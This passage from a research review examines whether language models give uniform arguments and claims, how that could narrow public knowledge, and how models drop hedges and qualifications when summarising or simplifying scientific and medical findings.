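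Most people presumably don't do this. Kirsten and colleagues call the variety that ordinary prompting produces "accessible diversity", to distinguish it from what a determined user can recover. In the cleanliness debate, only the moderate argument was accessible in this sense, even though four of the five models could also produce the arguments about hand washing and advertising.

### How fair the comparison with invited writers is

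An editor planning a debate has good reason to invite people who disagree, and little reason to invite two who will make the same argument. If nine people had been stopped in the street instead, several might well have said some version of "be clean, but don't overdo it". The 65.3 per cent figure therefore describes a curated debate, and the rate for the general public could be much lower. The comparison is a good guide to what readers would lose if a magazine's contributors let assistants choose their arguments, but it is weaker evidence that assistants' arguments vary less than those of the people who use them.

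The way Kim and colleagues summarised the models' essays may also widen the gap. Each model wrote several essays per debate, but the 3.4 per cent figure comes from comparing only one representative argument from each model. If that argument was the model's most typical one, the comparison left out any variety among its other essays. Groups of people would also look more alike if each group were represented only by its most typical argument.

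The editors' choices don't as easily explain why people's supporting reasons varied more than the models'. In 16 of the New York Times debates, at least three writers and all five models defended the same main argument, so Kim and colleagues compared their reasons for it. They found that 41.0 per cent of the human writers' reasons were unique, compared with 9.1 per cent of the models'. Asking for variety raised the models' rate to 22.9 per cent. Giving the same model different writers' arguments, tones and biographies raised it to only 18.4 per cent on average, so the human writers' more varied backgrounds don't seem to account for the whole difference. In a similar comparison using Boston Review, 42.2 per cent of people's reasons were unique, compared with 16.3 per cent of the models'.

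Human writers and models also gave different kinds of reasons. Human writers tended to name a specific case, such as the poor flood protection that Hurricane Sandy exposed, or a specific measure, such as bicycle lanes physically separated from cars. Models more often appealed to "research" without naming any, or recommended support and safeguards in general terms. Such claims are hard to dispute or check because they leave out where and when something happened.

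The models' training data may include some of the older debates, so Kim and colleagues looked separately at the six most recent Boston Review forums, published between May 2025 and February 2026. In those forums, 84.0 per cent of human arguments were unique, compared with 35.6 per cent of the models'. The researchers conclude that memorisation doesn't explain the pattern, which seems right. But the models' rate was almost twice the 18.4 per cent they had across all the forums, so the overall figure may overstate the gap on new questions. Six forums are too few to settle this, and only Gemini's training is known to have ended before all six appeared.

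Kim and colleagues caution that a distinctive argument isn't necessarily better, because they measured neither quality nor accuracy. One of the nine writers on cleanliness argued that the rules of suburban life are futile and that grace comes from accepting life's messiness. This may have made a memorable essay, but the moderate argument that all five models gave is more useful to someone who wants to know whether they wash too much. The uniformity matters more to a student looking for something to say, or to a newspaper whose contributors all consult the same assistants.

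### Automatic evaluators and common arguments

If the systems that score answers during training prefer common arguments, training will make those arguments even more common. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators. Two were reward models trained on human preferences, two used a language model to judge overall quality, one scored the quality of the argument, and one was a reward model for creative writing. The researchers compared essays whose main argument appeared more than once in a debate with essays whose main argument was unique.

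All six evaluators favoured the common arguments, in 59 to 75 per cent of debates among the human essays and 62 to 72 per cent among the models' essays, depending on the evaluator. Only one of these twelve results was too weak to rule out chance. When a person and a model had made the same argument, the two reward models trained on human preferences favoured the model's essay in every debate, while the creative-writing evaluator had no clear preference.

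The evaluators gave common arguments higher scores even when they scored a bare statement of the argument instead of the essay, so the effect goes beyond typicality bias, the raters' preference for familiar text. It is unknown whether such scores shaped the five models, since their developers may have used other evaluators. The common arguments may also have been better on average, since the evaluator of argument quality scored them higher too, and people may converge on an argument because it is sound.

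### Counting claims with Hill-Shannon diversity

Essays show how models argue, but many people use assistants to learn about a subject. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) studied epistemic diversity, which they define as the variety of claims about the world in a set of answers. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests per topic, such as a request for an essay. Software split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped them by meaning, putting two claims together if each implied the other.

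Counting the groups would give a claim that appears once as much weight as one that appears in every answer. Wright and colleagues used Hill-Shannon diversity instead, a measure that ecologists use for species:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i, and D is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. In the invented survey on income inequality, the shares are 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent. The sum in the exponent is about 1.17, so D is e^1.17, or 3.2. The respondents' answers are slightly less varied than four equally popular proposals would be.

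| Shares of the four proposals | Proposals that appear | Hill-Shannon diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4 | 4.0 |
| 55%, 20%, 15%, 10% | 4 | 3.2 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 4 | 1.2 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 1 | 1.0 |

The third row shows a model that gives every proposal at least once but nearly always gives the same one. A simple count of proposals would score it as high as the first row, while Hill-Shannon diversity scores it close to a model that never varies. A Hill-Shannon score of 2,000 also means twice as much variety as 1,000.

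The number of claims collected also affects the score. A few hundred claims may include almost everything a repetitive model can produce but only part of what a varied model can, so comparing samples of equal size would understate the difference. If many claims in a sample appear only once, many more probably haven't appeared yet. Wright and colleagues used this to estimate how complete each sample was, then reduced the more complete samples until they matched the least complete one.

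### Rising diversity, retrieval and model size

Over about three years, newer versions of Llama, Gemma and OpenAI's GPT models generally gave more varied claims than older ones. Qwen, the fourth model family, was the exception. GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o for variety. These results are good evidence that language models are not bound to become more uniform, at least on well-known topics. Some of the increase may just reflect more detailed answers, because the method counts partly overlapping claims as different.

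Giving a model passages from the top 20 Google results, a form of retrieval, made answers more varied. It added about 657 points to an average score of about 940. Retrieval helped more on topics where the search results were more varied. Topics associated with the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained the most, as did general concepts. Wright and colleagues suggest that searching from the United States left out material on some other countries.

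Larger models gave less varied claims than smaller ones. On the study's measure of variety, small models scored about 219 points higher than medium-sized ones, and large models about 186 points lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more, which narrows what they write about a topic. Kandpal's and Mallen's teams found that larger models know more rare facts, so the greater variety doesn't mean that small models know more. Some of it may be errors, because the measure doesn't check whether claims are true. The comparison covers open models with up to 72 billion parameters. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-5, the most varied model in the study.

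The claims also reflected what people write in English. For topics from eight countries, Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English version significantly better for five countries and the local version significantly better for none. All the questions were in English, so the result doesn't show what someone would get by asking in Korean or Portuguese. But an English speaker who asks about a Brazilian president is more likely to read what English sources emphasise than what Brazilians have written. A model's claims can therefore be varied and still come mainly from one group's account.

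### Why "18.7 per cent" has two versions

Every model gave less varied claims than the top 40 Google results for the same topics. The search results had an average diversity score of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the highest-scoring model. Search was therefore 18.7 per cent more diverse than GPT-5, or equivalently, GPT-5 was about 16 per cent less diverse than search. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a press release about the study, confuses the two percentages and describes GPT-5's answers as at least 18.7 per cent less varied.

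The real gap is probably somewhat larger than either figure, because the sample of web pages was less complete than the models' samples. The comparison describes what many people would encounter between them, not what one person learns from one answer, since hardly anyone reads 40 web pages on one topic or asks an assistant about it in 200 different ways. False claims on web pages also raise the score for search. Newer models have usually been more varied, so those released after GPT-5 (August 2025) may have narrowed the gap.

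### Whether different models resemble one another

If one assistant always gives the same answer, a user can try another, but this helps only if their answers differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. Each of 25 models answered every request 50 times. The researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity of pairs on a scale where 1 means identical.

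When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several identical phrases in a description of iPhone cases, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average.

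These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests have similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but the current version of their paper describes this range as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) calculated a better baseline from answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as metaphors comparing time to a river and to a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 because they shared a topic, length and style.

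Between 20 and 32 per cent of these different-idea pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the ideas. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61 per cent of all pairs from the same request did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models therefore repeat themselves two to three times as often as the shared request alone would explain, far less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret. The 50 most similar answers would come from about 22 models if the models were indistinguishable, and from one if they never resembled each other.

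Embeddings can also miss differences that matter to a reader. Wright and colleagues give an example in which a sentence calling Claude Shannon the father of information theory and a sentence denying it have a similarity of 0.94. When they applied Jiang and colleagues' method to the answers in their own study, the effects of retrieval and model size disappeared, along with most of the improvement over time. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, because models can include a wider range of facts while still writing much the same kind of answer.

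The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers seemed to form two groups, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 mostly newer models and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. In answers that Jiang's team had collected from 43 open models, the shares were 90.2 and 3.3 per cent. One metaphor dominated, and many others appeared rarely. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the example overstates how uniform models' answers usually are.

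Whether the 80.5 per cent figure means that models are repeating a majority answer depends on how many people would also choose a river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. Neither team measured this. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but didn't use it as a baseline, because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

They did find that prompt wording can reduce the repetition. When they asked models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent across the 12 topics, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. As with Verbalized Sampling, these prompts don't change the default answer.

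Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers and compared the averages with the scores of reward models. The scores matched the averages less closely for answers that people rated as similarly good and for those on which raters disagreed. The researchers conclude that reward models handle legitimate differences in taste badly. Some of this drop is expected, though, because even a good evaluator has little variation to predict when all the answers have similar average ratings.

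### Whether uniform answers could narrow what people know

If many people get their information from assistants that leave out unusual claims, those claims may eventually be forgotten. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) calls this knowledge collapse, a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for. He built a simulation to find out when it would happen.

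The simulation represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. Peterson calls the curve a metaphor and doesn't claim that truth has that shape. In each round, 25 simulated people decide whether to learn something and how. The traditional method, comparable to reading a whole book, draws a point from the full curve. The AI method is cheaper but draws only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, which excludes more than 40 per cent of the curve. The 100 most recent points make up public knowledge.

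People earn more when their point brings public knowledge closer to the true curve, so knowledge becomes more valuable as it grows scarcer. They notice this gradually from the results of earlier rounds and may return to the traditional method. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes that the existing range of public knowledge is all there is. The AI's limits shrink with that range. Peterson measures the outcome with the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1 like total variation distance.

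After nine generations, public knowledge was 0.09 from the truth when the AI method cost the same as the traditional one. When the AI method was 20 per cent cheaper, the distance was 0.22, which Peterson reports as 2.3 times further from the truth. At half price, the distance was 0.40, which he reports as 3.2 times further, but his distances imply more than four times.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If the AI method leaves out only what lies more than two standard deviations from the middle, about 5 per cent of the curve, the effect is minimal. People who quickly learn that rare knowledge is valuable can also make up for a large difference in price. Without new generations, the tails still thin, but the loss doesn't grow over time. The collapse therefore comes from people mistaking a narrowed range for the whole, not from cheap AI answers alone. Peterson suggests that chains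 of AI systems could have the same effect much faster, for example when someone reads an AI summary of an article that AI wrote from other AI-edited pages.

In a later model with a different mechanism, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026, *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*) assume that good decisions require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. People who study their own situation also add a little to the general stock. If an AI agent gives them tailored recommendations, they have less reason to do this, and the general stock stops growing. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary of this work, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), society's useful general knowledge could gradually disappear. In this model, even accurate and varied advice could do this harm, because it would discourage people from learning.

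Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, used actual language models to test whether several different models would withstand repeated training on AI-written text better than one. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. In each of ten rounds, the copies generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and used to train all the copies again. They then tested how well the models predicted real text.

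A single model trained on all the data did best for the first two or three rounds, then deteriorated quickly. A group of four models had the best average over all ten rounds. When the models were nearly three times as large, a group of 16 did best. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round reduced the deterioration but hardly changed the best number of models.

The experiment supports keeping models different from one another, but having several companies build them doesn't ensure this. Hodel and West's copies differed because each had learned from separate text, whereas commercial developers train on much of the same web. The five models in Kim and colleagues' study each came from a different company and still made almost the same arguments. The experiment was also limited to models with at most 350 million parameters, and it measured how well they predicted text,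 not how many different claims they made.

Experiments of this kind can exaggerate the danger to real systems. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on model collapse, in which models deteriorate when trained on earlier models' output. They found eight definitions of the term and concluded that several of the predicted disasters depend on unrealistic conditions and are easy to avoid.

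Knowledge collapse itself remains a prediction. Researchers have observed that models leave things out. For example, when Peterson had two small models list twenty languages 100 times each, Italian appeared 508 times and sign languages only once, although by his figures slightly more people use sign languages than speak Italian. Researchers have also found that newer models make more varied claims, which goes against a steady decline. But these studies all measured models' answers. None followed a population over time to see whether the range of things people knew narrowed.

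Retrieval could lose its advantage if the documents come from the same models. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes simulations in which a model's answers became much more uniform when it retrieved text it had written. This would be hard to detect in practice. If a journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and writes an article based on the answer, the article is human-written but contains the model's choices. A filter for AI-generated text would let it through, and a model could later retrieve it as apparent confirmation of those choices.

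## How qualifications disappear when text is condensed or simplified

A model that answers from memory may leave out a qualification because it can't recall it. But models also often omit qualifications when they summarize an article the user has pasted in, even though the qualifications are in the text. Researchers have studied this mainly in scientific and medical writing, where a few words can determine whom a finding applies to and how far to trust it.

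### How one finding turns into general advice

Suppose a trial of a blood pressure drug reports the result in the first row of this table. Each later row adds one change of the kind that shortens a sentence or makes it livelier.

| Change | Resulting sentence | What the reader no longer learns |
|---|---|---|
| None | Among 412 patients over 60, the drug lowered systolic blood pressure by an average of 5 mmHg over 12 weeks, and it may reduce the risk of stroke. | |
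| Leave out the patients and the duration | The drug lowered systolic blood pressure by an average of 5 mmHg, and it may reduce the risk of stroke. | Nobody under 60 took part |
| Leave out the size of the effect | The drug lowered blood pressure, and it may reduce the risk of stroke. | The benefit was modest |
| Turn past tense into present | The drug lowers blood pressure, and it may reduce the risk of stroke. | This is the result of one trial |
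| Replace "may" with "does" | The drug lowers blood pressure and reduces the risk of stroke. | The trial didn't establish an effect on strokes |
| Turn the result into advice | People with high blood pressure should take the drug. | The researchers recommended nothing |

The sentences are true until the tense changes, because the drug did lower blood pressure in the trial. After that, they make claims the trial can't support.

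A real summary can make several of these changes at once. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives the example of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original study concluded that a weekly dose of either 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim about safety, which the original conclusion didn't mention.

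### How often summaries broaden a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were of full medical articles. The researchers counted a text as generalised if any statement of its results was in the present tense, recommended an action or was a generic. A generic is a claim about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most", for example "statins reduce cardiovascular events".

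Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many percentage points higher that share was in the newer models' summaries of the same abstracts.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
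| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

The study's headline range of 26 to 73 per cent covers the first three models. Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader for every model tested this way except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and raised the overall odds of a generalised conclusion by 90 per cent. Summaries were rarely narrower than the original abstracts. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 100 abstracts and narrowed three.

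Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to do worse, but the trend differed between developers. LLaMA's increase grew from 31 points in version 2 to 69 in version 3.3. OpenAI's went from 30 points for GPT-4 Turbo to 45 for ChatGPT-4o, then down to 21 for ChatGPT-4.5. The researchers also recommend Claude because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. That is true of Claude 2, whose summaries were no broader than the originals, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's increase was almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's. The Live Science headline *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* is itself a generic, since it doesn't hold for at least one of the chatbots.

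Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. Such conclusions were less than 4.85 times as common, because odds rise faster than frequency. If half of the experts' summaries contained one, for example, 83 per cent of the models' summaries would. The experts were also writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have exaggerated more.

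The study's coding makes its results harder to interpret. A single result in the present tense is enough for a text to count as generalised, because generics are in the present tense by definition and so is most advice. For the older models, the study lists the types of change for eight combinations of model and prompt, and in all eight the number of broadened summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense. Some of these changes are small. DeepSeek's summary of a study of weight-loss surgery mainly changed "was associated" to "is associated", and still specified the patients (adults with obesity) and the comparison with people who had no surgery.

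Peters and Chin-Yee treat any broadening as a fault when the user has asked only for a summary, and they didn't check whether other evidence justified the broader claims. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, replies that whether a change is a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. A patient deciding about surgery wants to know what it does now, so the present tense is natural. But the patient would be badly misled if the summary dropped the words "adults with obesity", and a count that treats these two changes alike can't show how often the serious one happens. Experts interviewed by Live Science also pointed to the small number of prompts and the lack of texts in other languages.

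### How people and models read unquantified claims

Whether a change of tense matters depends partly on whether readers notice it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine, to rate 18 research conclusions. Each conclusion had a generic version, a past-tense version, and a version with "might" or "the study suggests". Among other things, participants rated how widely each finding applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each answered the same survey 50 times.

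Across all the groups, putting a generic in the past tense lowered this rating by 0.36 points, and hedging it lowered the rating by 0.30. Wording therefore has only a moderate effect on how broadly readers take a claim. The reader's background mattered about as much, with psychologists rating generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did and biomedical researchers rating them 0.48 points lower. A scientist who writes "statins reduce cardiovascular events" for colleagues may therefore mean something narrower than the public will understand. ChatGPT-5 rated generics 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.53 points higher.

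Peters and colleagues also asked people and models which wording would best report a significant result of medium size. Sixty-four per cent of the people chose "this study suggests" and 6 per cent chose the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52 per cent of the time, often because it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek mostly agreed with the people. But an earlier DeepSeek model had produced some of the broadest summaries, so the wording a model chooses when asked may be a poor guide to how it summarises.

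### Tests of models from 2026

More recent work focuses on the change from "may" to "does". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, or to rewrite them for the New York Times or for a patient. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. Its judgments were closer to the human average than a typical person's were, but people agreed only weakly with one another, so the exact rates are uncertain. The table shows the results for the largest model tested from each of three companies.

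| Model | News version: more certain | News version: less certain | Radiology paraphrase: more certain | Radiology paraphrase: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

All three increased the certainty of radiology sentences more often than they reduced it. This can change treatment, for example if a doctor reads that a patient's lung disease explains an abnormality when the radiologist had named it only as one possible explanation. In news writing, though, GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them. Weakening claims is also an error because it makes well-supported findings look doubtful.

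Small changes can add up when a text passes through an assistant several times. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 per cent of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. The scientific sentences changed mostly in the first round.

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) found larger losses with whole clinical documents. They marked 9,184 expressions such as "possible pneumonia" and "cannot exclude" in 1,200 hospital documents, then had three models summarise each document for another clinician and rewrite it for the patient. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five of the expressions into definite statements. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, none of which was its developer's strongest.

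*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compares human summaries with those of stronger models in a broader test, using GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. Raters who didn't know which summaries were human still ranked the human one higher in 66 to 90 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model and the type of text. They found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source, but found those of GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent.

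Other studies find no such gap. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports that result for summaries of a medical consensus on knee rehabilitation. *ReLay* (2026) cites work in which models' plain-language health summaries were as good as human ones, and occasionally better, in readability, informativeness and adherence to guidelines. A summary can score well on these measures and still drop a "may", which a rater could easily overlook unless asked to check for it. None of the 2026 tests repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's coding, so they don't show whether the rates of 26 to 73 per cent still hold.

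### What requests for simple language leave out

Summaries lose qualifications even when the user asks only for a shorter text, and asking for simple language can remove more. In *Simplifications are Absolutists*, Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025) asked five models to define English words with several distinct meanings. They asked in three ways: for a definition, for a definition "in simple language", and for an explanation "like I am 5 years old". They counted an answer as complete if it gave every meaning, mentioned that there were others, or asked which one the user meant.

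| Model | Ordinary definition | Simple language | For a five-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B A3B | 84% | 44% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80% | 37% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 31% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 22% | 1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 69% | 25% | 2% |

GPT-4o mini's ordinary definition of "bat" included both the animal and the sports equipment, but its simple definition included only the animal. Incomplete answers were most likely to include the more common meanings. Here oversimplification also favours the majority, meaning the most frequent use of a word.

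One meaning of "bat" may be enough for a real five-year-old. But adults who are learning English also ask for simple language, and someone who had seen the word in a report of a cricket match would come away with the wrong meaning and no hint that another exists. Briefly mentioning that the word has other meanings would have counted as complete, and would hardly have made the answer too difficult.

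### Ambiguity collapse

People who understand the words "qualified" and "hate speech" still disagree about which job applicants and posts they describe, and a dictionary can't settle those disagreements as it can settle what "bat" means in a cricket report. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term in its title for cases in which a model settles on one of several legitimate interpretations of a word, bypassing the discussion through which people normally work out such meanings.

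In 2023 an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and it asked ChatGPT about the books instead of having staff review each one. A yes or no answer about a novel depends on what counts as depicting a sex act, such as whether a passing reference is enough. Librarians who disagreed about this would have had to debate it. If the district relied only on the model's answer, it could apply an interpretation that nobody there had chosen.

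Gur-Arieh and colleagues sort the risks into three levels. At the process level, people lose the chance to think a question through. For example, a Khan Academy tutoring chatbot gave a student one fixed meaning for the green light in *The Great Gatsby*, which readers can interpret in many ways. At the output level, the answer may omit reasonable interpretations, force a borderline case into a category, or present the model's own criteria as neutral. At the ecosystem level, one interpretation can become the standard because other people and systems reuse it. Groups that cooperate under a deliberately vague goal may also come into conflict once a model makes them define it.

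Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that choosing an interpretation isn't always harmful, since an assistant that asked about every vague word would be useless. People and institutions also settle meanings all the time, but they argue that a court has to give reasons and its ruling can be appealed, whereas a model applies its reading to huge numbers of requests without such procedures. Their paper is a taxonomy with examples, and it doesn't measure how often models do this or how often users object. Still, it is useful to distinguish leaving out something the source contained, as when a summary drops "over 60", from supplying a definition that nobody gave, as when a model labels an applicant "qualified".

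### When simplification helps readers

A qualification doesn't help readers who can't understand it. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment on this point. Its 4,563 participants received either original texts or versions simplified by Google's Gemini. The 31 texts came from six areas, including law, finance and medical research. The researchers wrote the multiple-choice questions before seeing the simplified versions, so the questions couldn't favour information that those versions had kept.

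Readers of the simplified texts answered 48.2 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3 per cent for readers of the originals. For medical research papers, the gain was 14.6 percentage points. Overall, readers of the simplified texts still scored about four points higher when they couldn't look back at the text.

The simplification system was developed with unusual care. A second model divided each original into separate claims, looked for each claim in the new version and scored eight kinds of error, such as lost nuance and invented facts. Over 824 rounds, a third model revised the instructions to improve readability and reduce errors. An ordinary request to "make this simpler" involves no such process, so it may produce worse results.

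The study also leaves open how well the qualifications came through. Each text had only two questions, so many conditions and exceptions went untested. The scoring counted a loss of specificity, such as dropping a patient's age group, only a quarter as much as a factual error, so it did less to make the system keep such details. Readers of the simplified versions were also more confident in their answers, including in biology and in literature and philosophy, where the researchers don't list gains in accuracy. Even so, the result is strong evidence against treating every simplification as a loss, because readers of the original medical papers understood less despite having all the qualifications in front of them.

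### Evidence on the causes

The need to shorten a text probably explains only some of the lost qualifications, because models leave out more of what matters than people do. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the human summaries were shorter than the models' and still more faithful. Models also altered certainty when they didn't need to shorten anything. In Belem and colleagues' tests, this happened in 37.5 to 64 per cent of paraphrases of scientific findings, and comparing texts of similar length didn't fully remove the effect.

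Larger models may not be better at keeping qualifications in compressed text. *When Less is More* (2026), a study of models that compress passages and reconstruct them, found that larger ones kept the gist better but were less sensitive to details such as what a qualifier applies to. In one example, a model reconstructed "The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin" as "Except for the dwarves, Thorin is funny."

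A second proposed cause is that people prefer easy, confident text and preference training teaches models to produce it. There is good evidence that people prefer such text. Im and Färber (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, showed scientists from other fields summaries of computer science papers and simplified versions by GPT-4o mini. The readers found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgments. On the effect of training, Belem and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues. In that study, reward models and human preference data penalised expressions of uncertainty, and a preference for confident wording emerged after RLHF. The study concerned answers to questions, so applying it to summaries is still a conjecture.

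The survey on generics also complicates this explanation, because people who had to choose a wording overwhelmingly picked the cautious "this study suggests". People may value caution when they think about it but overlook it when comparing two long answers, though nobody has tested this on the raters who train models. Peters and Chin-Yee support the explanation by pointing out that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released as a preview, broadened claims less than ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 did. This is weak evidence, because the two newer Claude models weren't previews and broadened claims no more than ChatGPT-4.5 did, and a preview model may have had as much preference training as a full release.

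Models could also have learned to overstate from human science writing. More than half of the 200 abstracts in Peters and Chin-Yee's study already contained a generalised conclusion. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5 per cent of abstracts on AI evaluation generalise from results for particular models to AI as a whole. Findings may also be stated more strongly in abstracts than in the full papers. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a model usually rated papers' main results as stronger when judging from the abstract than from the discussion, at least in some fields. An assistant that can't get past a journal's paywall may therefore start from a text that already lacks some of the paper's qualifications.

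Copying human writers can't fully explain why models overstate findings, because some models overstate more than those writers do. Belem and colleagues' judge found a change in certainty in 23.9 per cent of real news reports of the findings, compared with 44 to 75 per cent of the five main models' news versions. The comparison is rough, because the journalists may have had different aims and more context. Asking for news did lead some models to adopt its conventions, such as opening with "Scientists have discovered". The researchers also tested whether models strengthen claims they already agree with, and found no meaningful connection.

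If training text teaches models to drop qualifications, this effect may be getting stronger. According to *SciZoom* (2026), words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8 per cent less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use. Models may be removing caution from papers that later models will learn from, but authors' own habits could also have changed.

### Remedies

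Instructions work better when they name what the model should keep. The accuracy prompt that backfired for Peters and Chin-Yee asked models not to introduce any inaccuracies. They compare the effect to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but this explanation is speculative. Belem and colleagues added an instruction to preserve the meaning, then one to avoid unsupported content, then one to preserve the level of certainty. Together these cut the share of altered paraphrases from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent and the share of altered news versions from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent. Only the instruction about certainty removed the tendency to overstate, largely by balancing overstatements with understatements. Du and colleagues found that telling models to preserve uncertain statements didn't fully prevent their loss.

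Adding one sentence to the prompt can help a lot when the model has the missing information. When Ellinger and colleagues added a reminder that some words have more than one meaning, Llama 4 Maverick's share of complete answers for a five-year-old rose by 51 percentage points. But the reminder also lowered GPT-4o mini's score on ordinary definitions by 17 points. In *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents*, Dewri (2025) asked GPT-4o whether an engineering association would erase personal data under European law. The answer began with "Yes" and left out the law's exceptions. The exceptions appeared when Dewri added "Provide a comprehensive answer", but a user has to suspect that exceptions exist before asking for them.

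The evidence on temperature is conflicting. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76 per cent lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased changes in certainty for every model, mostly towards greater confidence. The studies used different models and measured different things, so both results may be right. A low temperature is therefore not a general safeguard, and most people who use a chatbot's website can't change the setting.

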